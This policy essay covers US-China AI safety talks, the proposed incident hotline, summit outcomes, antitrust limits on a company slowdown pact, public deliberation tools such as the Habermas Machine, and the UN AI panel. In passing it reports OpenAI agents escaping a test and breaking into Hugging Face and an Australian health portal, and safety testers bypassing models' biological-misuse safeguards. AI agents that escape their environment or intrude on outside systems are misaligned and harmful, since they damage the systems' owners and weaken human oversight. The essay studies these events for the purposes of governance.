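The Communist Party's journal *Qiushi* also carried a warning about advanced AI in November. The warning doesn't oblige Chinese companies to do anything, but together with Xi's remarks, it suggests that concern about AI is acceptable at the top of the party, which makes it safer for Chinese officials and scientists to raise the subject.

### Whether the dialogue works

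The two sides have held at least one session of the dialogue, in New York, a few days before the two presidents formally established it. It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place as a separate meeting. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi called for more communication on AI safety at Shenzhen, according to Xinhua, but its account doesn't describe any such exchange.

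The arrangement ties AI safety to trade, which has an advantage because Bessent and He talk often and have authority from their presidents. But the published Chinese summary of their November 6 video call did not mention AI, though it covered China's "serious concern" over new American restrictions at length, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). Ten days later the United States tightened its chip controls again, this time including overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead anyway, which is mildly encouraging. The presidents agreed to maintain the two countries' trade truce, which is due to expire in January 2027, but its fate seems to depend on their next meeting, as AsiaOne reported. A serious trade dispute could still interrupt the talks on AI.

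The talks may also need different participants. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that each delegation combine senior officials with technical experts, and that the two sides exchange good practice rather than try to negotiate an arms-control agreement. The talks would leave out export controls and concentrate on shared problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems. This narrower agenda would make the dialogue easier to sustain but much less likely to restrain either country's developers.

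The incident channel is the most concrete result so far. It could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape during a test and break into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers and might retaliate unless someone in Washington quickly explained what had happened.

To send that warning, the US government would have to know about the accident. OpenAI discovered what its agents had done only after they had broken into Hugging Face, so no channel between governments could have carried a warning in time. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days, which is useful for learning lessons but far too slow to prevent a retaliatory cyberattack. For a hotline to work, each country therefore also needs fast internal reporting.

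The channel also needs people to answer it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that it was unclear which incidents would count. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American offices and agencies with some role in frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for testing models or for diplomacy with China about risk. China's ministries have a similar problem.

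Governments may not use a hotline even when they have one. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defense ministry declined a call from the American defense secretary. Officials might be even more reluctant to report an AI accident, because doing so could reveal what their country's best models can do.

### The case that the meetings add up

People who think the meetings have been worthwhile can point to Britain's institute, which didn't exist before Bletchley and had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025. In one comparison, its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around a model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for one released six months later. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. No government could have made such a comparison before 2023, and one-off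 testing wouldn't have shown the change.

Knowledge has also passed from one institution to another. Bengio led the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley and now co-chairs the UN panel. By the time the American and Chinese presidents decided to restart official talks, both countries had experts who had already discussed loss of control with each other in unofficial talks.

Some voluntary promises have become law. California's law of September 2025 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models contains similar commitments, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Both resemble the Seoul commitments, except that a public authority can now punish a company. These measures are the best evidence that the meetings have together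 produced governance.

It is hard to say how much credit the summits deserve. Anthropic had published its first framework before Bletchley, the European Commission had proposed the AI Act two years earlier, and Britain announced its safety institute a week before the summit began. Hosting the summit gave Britain a good reason to announce something, but it might have created the institute anyway. The Hugging Face break-in also prompted much of the activity in September 2026. The US-China dialogue is a partial exception, because Trump and Xi had agreed to it in May, before OpenAI knew about the incident.

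### The case that capability has raced ahead

The opposing case starts with the fact that, in three years, no summit declaration or agreement between Washington and Beijing has required a company to delay a model or given outsiders the right to inspect one. Governments can test frontier models largely because companies let them. The thresholds promised in Seoul never became an international standard, and Anthropic abandoned the clearest company pledge to stop.

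Meanwhile, AI improved very quickly. The length of tasks that AI can complete had been doubling every seven months, and even at that older pace it would have grown about 15-fold between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits. An official who helped write the Bletchley declaration was thinking mainly about chatbots, but by the New Delhi summit companies were selling agents that could work alone for hours.

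Three years is a short time in diplomacy, and the START negotiations took nine, but AI developers aren't waiting for the diplomats. The slow pace would be easier to defend if the demands had grown with each meeting. They grew from Bletchley to Seoul but shrank in Paris and New Delhi. The Call for Control returned to much of Seoul's agenda, but without the two countries that matter most.

The disappointing record also doesn't show that one decisive agreement would have worked better. Trump and Xi didn't even discuss what a minimum guardrail would be, and Trump opposed strong regulation, so he was unlikely to sign MIRI's draft treaty. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. A larger conference would face the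 same conflict between safety and competition.

The evidence suggests that the talks have done more to inform governments than to restrain AI developers. Governments know far more about frontier AI than they did in 2023, and officials in Washington and Beijing have started talking about accidents. But the binding rules have come from legislatures, which can punish companies. The United States and China, the two governments with the most power over frontier developers, have not accepted any common limits on those developers.

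Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Without settling their rivalry, they could make the September agreement more useful by publishing a list of incidents that require an alert, naming the offices that will send and receive alerts, and setting a date for the first drill.

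## Who takes part, and whether wider deliberation improves decisions

If the United States and China ever agree on common limits, most of the people affected will have had no say. Including more parties might make an agreement fairer or wiser, but each party with a veto could also block it.

### What each party brings and can block

| Party | What it brings | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Legal power over nearly all the leading developers | Any worldwide limit on training |
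| Other states | Customers, chip-making equipment, sites for data centers | Sales and supplies under their own laws |
| Companies | Knowledge of unreleased models | Outside testing, where no law requires it |
| Scientists | Evidence about dangers and safeguards | Research that they refuse to do |
| The public | Consent, and knowledge of how AI affects daily life | Laws, by voting out the politicians who support them |

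Some states have more power than their AI industries suggest. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept those machines out of China since 2019. A treaty that restricted chips would be much harder to enforce without the Netherlands.

Australia had no comparable power in 2026. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, the country's public health system. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August but notified the government only on September 10, through a public mailbox, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). Görgen mainly objects that governments of the Global South "watch from the sidelines" while American companies write the rules. Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been discussing a Standards Authority for Frontier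 AI, which would define how companies report incidents. They plan to launch it by early 2027. OpenAI left the Australian case off its own published list of incidents, so other countries have good reason to want a say in how the reporting rules are written.

### Small groups and large ones

A small group can usually agree faster. Suppose each party has a veto and a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is 90% with two parties, 70% with seven, 36% with 20, and about 1 in 20,000 with the 193 members of the UN. Majority voting avoids this problem, but a country that loses the vote may ignore the result, and the vote achieves little if that country is the United States or China.

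Wide participation can produce a better decision but take far too long. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates objected that the old system might be unfair to the elderly and took too little account of medical urgency. The process took 20 years and many rounds of consultation, and it produced a new formula based on ten factors that both doctors and patient groups praised.

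One compromise is to involve more people as the risk rises. Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, want seven groups to take part in governing AI: engineers, academics, elected representatives, civil society, industry, affected communities and international partners. For low-risk uses of AI, public comments and hearings might be enough. Medium-risk uses would go to citizen panels, and for high-risk uses the groups would share binding authority, including vetoes.

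Whether those vetoes make people safer depends on what happens when the parties disagree. Requiring everyone's consent lets a single worried party stop a model's launch, but it also lets a single careless party prevent a shutdown. A sensible rule might therefore require many parties to approve a dangerous step but let a few halt one. Sahoo and Chhawacharia concede that their plan has limited means of making powerful companies or states comply.

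### When companies talk to each other

The few leading AI companies could slow development quickly by agreeing to do so, but such an agreement may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing a method for detecting rogue agents probably wouldn't violate it. Agreeing to delay every company's next model by six months is legally much riskier, because subscribers would keep paying while the products improved more slowly.

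On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for companies to slow down together. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly supported his proposals the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman later said his company did not need to wait for an exemption. His policy chief confirmed it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

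On September 18, four subscribers sued the companies, asking for triple damages and an order to stop. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that their complaint relies on public statements and press reports. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance, and the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead attorney said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled its safety. Both sides agree that AI may be dangerous, but they disagree about who may decide how to respond.

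The companies have found little sympathy in the Trump administration. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in a personal capacity that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought they wanted to keep new competitors out. The administration later called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. Congress has been more open to the idea. At one stage in 2026, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). No exemption was in force when the subscribers sued.

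Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance from regulators could help. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse to restrict competition. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept safety as a justification for suppressing competition, and a judge could rule the same way on a slowdown in AI.

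In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. This guidance doesn't stop customers from suing, and customers brought the September case.

Miller argues in *4 Paths to AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Companies that register a joint research venture under a 1984 law face ordinary rather than triple damages if they lose a lawsuit over it. That helps with research on monitoring AI agents but not with a promise to hold back products. Legislation is the safest course for a slowdown. Companies may lobby together for a limit, and if Congress imposes one, they can obey it without any agreement among themselves. This route also gives elected representatives a say, although it is slower than a call between four chief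 executives.

### What public deliberation has achieved

Consulting the public can change participants' views, help them agree, or affect what a government or company does. A consultation can do one of these without doing the others.

Deliberative polls are good at measuring changes in people's views. Organizers survey a representative sample, give participants balanced briefing materials and time to question experts, and then survey them again. A control group that doesn't deliberate shows whether opinion was changing anyway. In 2019, 523 American voters spent a weekend in Texas discussing national policy. The share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to stay fell from 79% to 40%, but Congress didn't change the law as a result.

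Researchers have since used the method for questions about AI. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* reports that Meta's 2023 forum on generative AI engaged 1,545 people. Most participants in each of the four countries thought chatbots could use past conversations to improve their answers, provided that users knew. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on automated decisions. The law covers algorithms that help decide matters such as who gets a loan, so even a clear result would offer little evidence about superintelligence. Colorado's legislature had also postponed the law two months before the poll.

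Citizens' assemblies usually aim for joint recommendations. A panel of 11 people followed the events around the Bletchley summit in 2023 and asked for a global governing body for AI that included citizens, but governments didn't create one. In early 2024, 60 randomly chosen Belgians met over three weekends and wrote advice on AI for their government, which was then chairing the EU's ministerial meetings. Both panels showed that ordinary people could agree on recommendations about AI, but they didn't show that people in power would follow those recommendations.

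Taiwan had more success with a narrower question. In March 2024 its government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people, and about 450 then met online to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. They strongly supported holding platforms responsible for such advertisements, and parliament passed a law along those lines in July. The government already wanted to act, so the deliberation may have mattered mainly because it showed that voters would accept strict rules.

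In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, that let the public influence a model directly. About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot's behavior and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. Anthropic turned the popular proposals into a "constitution", about half of which overlapped with its own, and trained a research model on it. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's rules and was about as good at language and math. In 2024 Anthropic used one principle from this work, on respecting disability rights, for its commercial model Claude 3.

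That was a real but small effect on a product. It also involved little deliberation, because participants didn't have to answer each other's arguments.

### The Habermas Machine

Citizens' assemblies are hard to enlarge because thousands of people can't all speak in one room. Tessler and colleagues describe this as part of a "trilemma" that the political scientist James Fishkin identified, in which mass participation, equal influence and careful discussion are difficult to combine. A national referendum gives everyone an equal vote but doesn't make anyone think hard about the issue, while an assembly of 60 people can discuss it carefully but leaves out nearly everybody.

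Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to make careful discussion possible for more people. It works as follows:

1. Each member of a group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
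4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner.
5. Members criticize the winning statement, and the machine repeats the process to revise it.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the machine in Britain with 5,734 people across several experiments and published the results in *Science* in 2024. About 56% of participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Groups were less divided after the process, and the researchers got similar results with a demographically representative British sample. The machine at first weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but gave minority opinions extra weight after it received the criticisms.

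The experiments show that AI can help small groups find wording they accept and become less divided. They don't show that the groups made better decisions, because a question such as the right voting age has no correct answer to check them against. The participants also had no stake in the outcome, whereas governments negotiating over chips might use the same AI to discover how much they could get each other to concede.

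Later work has concentrated on scale and trust. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that however fast the mediator is, people still have to read, write and return to the discussion, and proposes giving each person an AI representative that deliberates for them. This would let millions take part, but it would lose much of the purpose of deliberation. If a good argument changes your representative's position, you haven't changed your own mind, and you may reject the result.

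AI facilitation may also discourage people from taking part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports an experiment with a representative sample of 1,850 people in Germany. Those who read about deliberation facilitated by AI were less willing to take part, and expected lower quality, than those who read about deliberation facilitated by humans. People who saw AI as risky reacted more negatively. A discussion of AI safety facilitated by AI could therefore lose many of the people who worry most about the subject.

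### Can the public judge such questions?

The obvious objection to all these exercises is that most people know very little about AI. A result by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet shows that this matters when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose a question has a right answer and each voter independently has a 60% chance of choosing it. The majority in a group of 11 will be right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. If each voter has only a 40% chance, the majority in the group of 101 will be right about 2% of the time.

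Larger groups therefore help when people are slightly better than chance and make different mistakes. The public may be worse than chance at judging whether a particular alignment method will work, and adding more people would then make the decision worse. No expert has the right answer to whether a 1% risk of extinction is acceptable in exchange for curing cancer sooner. The public is well placed to judge that kind of question once experts have explained the options. Experts don't always agree on the facts either. For example, weeks of argument barely changed the superforecasters' and AI specialists' differing estimates of extinction risk.

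Condorcet's result also depends on voters making mistakes independently. If all 101 voters hear the same misleading presentation, they may all make the same mistake. The organizers choose the speakers, the briefing materials and the question, so they can influence the answer without telling anyone how to vote. They can reduce this influence by letting opponents approve the materials and by letting participants call their own witnesses. The influence they have through choosing the question is harder to reduce. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, whose partners included Microsoft and PayPal, consulted 503 people in India and the United States. It asked how people should use AI agents and where users saw the most value in them. The answers are useful to companies that sell agents, but both questions presuppose that companies will build them.

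Companies can also consult people without being bound by the results. Stanford CDDRL says the forum helps companies develop products that respond to public opinion, which leaves the companies to decide how to respond. CIP, which has since joined the project, argues in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that companies are already settling such questions by releasing agents, so the public needs to be heard quickly. Advice that companies may ignore is still better than none, but they can use it to make their plans look more democratic than they are.

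President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's citizens' convention on climate "without filter", but he rejected or weakened many of the 149 proposals it made in 2020. Its members rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average. A body that commissions a deliberation could avoid some of this disappointment by stating beforehand which decisions are open and promising to respond publicly to each recommendation by a set date.

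AI assistance adds a further risk, because the system helping people deliberate may steer them. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote about social media, some with a writing assistant that favored one side. The assistant influenced what they wrote and also the opinions they expressed afterward. Steering doesn't even require a biased model. Suppose a mediator has two draft statements and predicts how five people would rate them out of ten:

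| Draft | Predicted ratings | Average | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | 9, 9, 9, 9, 1 | 7.4 | 1 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 |

A rule that maximizes average satisfaction can select a different option from one that protects the least satisfied person. Researchers tried both kinds of rule in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine. Neither rule is neutral, so whoever chooses the rule influences the result.

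The goal of finding common ground isn't neutral either. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that Habermas himself never wanted to organize deliberation around consensus. A statement that everyone accepts may leave out the point that most needed discussion, as AI summit declarations often did.

Tessler and colleagues reply that an explicit voting rule at least lets people see and change how the machine weighs their views, which is harder with a human mediator. They also want tools that continuously check whether the machine represents people faithfully. These are good safeguards for a debate about the voting age, but in a debate about limits on frontier AI, Google DeepMind would still have a conflict of interest.

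### The dispute over the UN's scientific panel

Scientists are supposed to supply facts that all parties can accept, but the UN's scientific panel on AI has already shown how hard it is to keep politics out of this work.

The first dispute over the UN's AI panel was about its independence. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel through which governments might influence it. Both sides had a reasonable argument, since governments tend to ignore findings they had no part in requesting, but a panel that needs their approval may soften its conclusions.

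The UN's climate panel accepts that danger. Governments help set its questions and approve the summaries of its reports, so they can't easily disown the findings later. But each round of assessment takes six or seven years. The AI panel reports every year and can publish shorter briefs in between, like the one on the Hugging Face break-in. Oweke notes that these briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Publishing them is probably still the right choice for a fast-moving technology, provided that the panel corrects its mistakes openly.

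Nearly all governments agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies, yet four of its 40 members have their main jobs at American ones. If they were excluded, the panel would lose some of the few people who have worked with the most advanced models. Because the panel seeks consensus, these four might be able to weaken a sentence even though the other 36 could outvote them. Governments couldn't agree on how the panel should set its working rules, so the founding resolution left this out. A rule that members must stand aside from any finding about their employer would be a good start.

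The second dispute was over the definition of AI in the panel's July 2026 report. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compared it with earlier official definitions. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI as a system that pursues "human-defined objectives", but it dropped that phrase in 2023. The EU's AI Act still describes AI as a system that someone designed to operate with some autonomy. The panel's definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor designers. Salvaggio fears that policies based on it will overlook the people responsible for what AI does.

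The panel's own report partly answers this criticism by naming design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm. There is also a technical reason not to return to the 2019 wording. OpenAI's agents may have been dangerous because they pursued goals that no person had defined, and a definition shouldn't exclude the systems that most need attention. But Salvaggio is right that the wording matters, because legislators copy official definitions, as the EU did with much of the OECD's, and a company in court would rather discuss what its system learned than its engineers' decisions.

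People design AI systems and the systems also learn, so no experiment could have settled this argument. The panel had to choose which fact to put in the definition, and would have had to even if no government or company had tried to influence it. It could have included both by describing AI as systems that people design and train, and that may come to pursue goals nobody intended.
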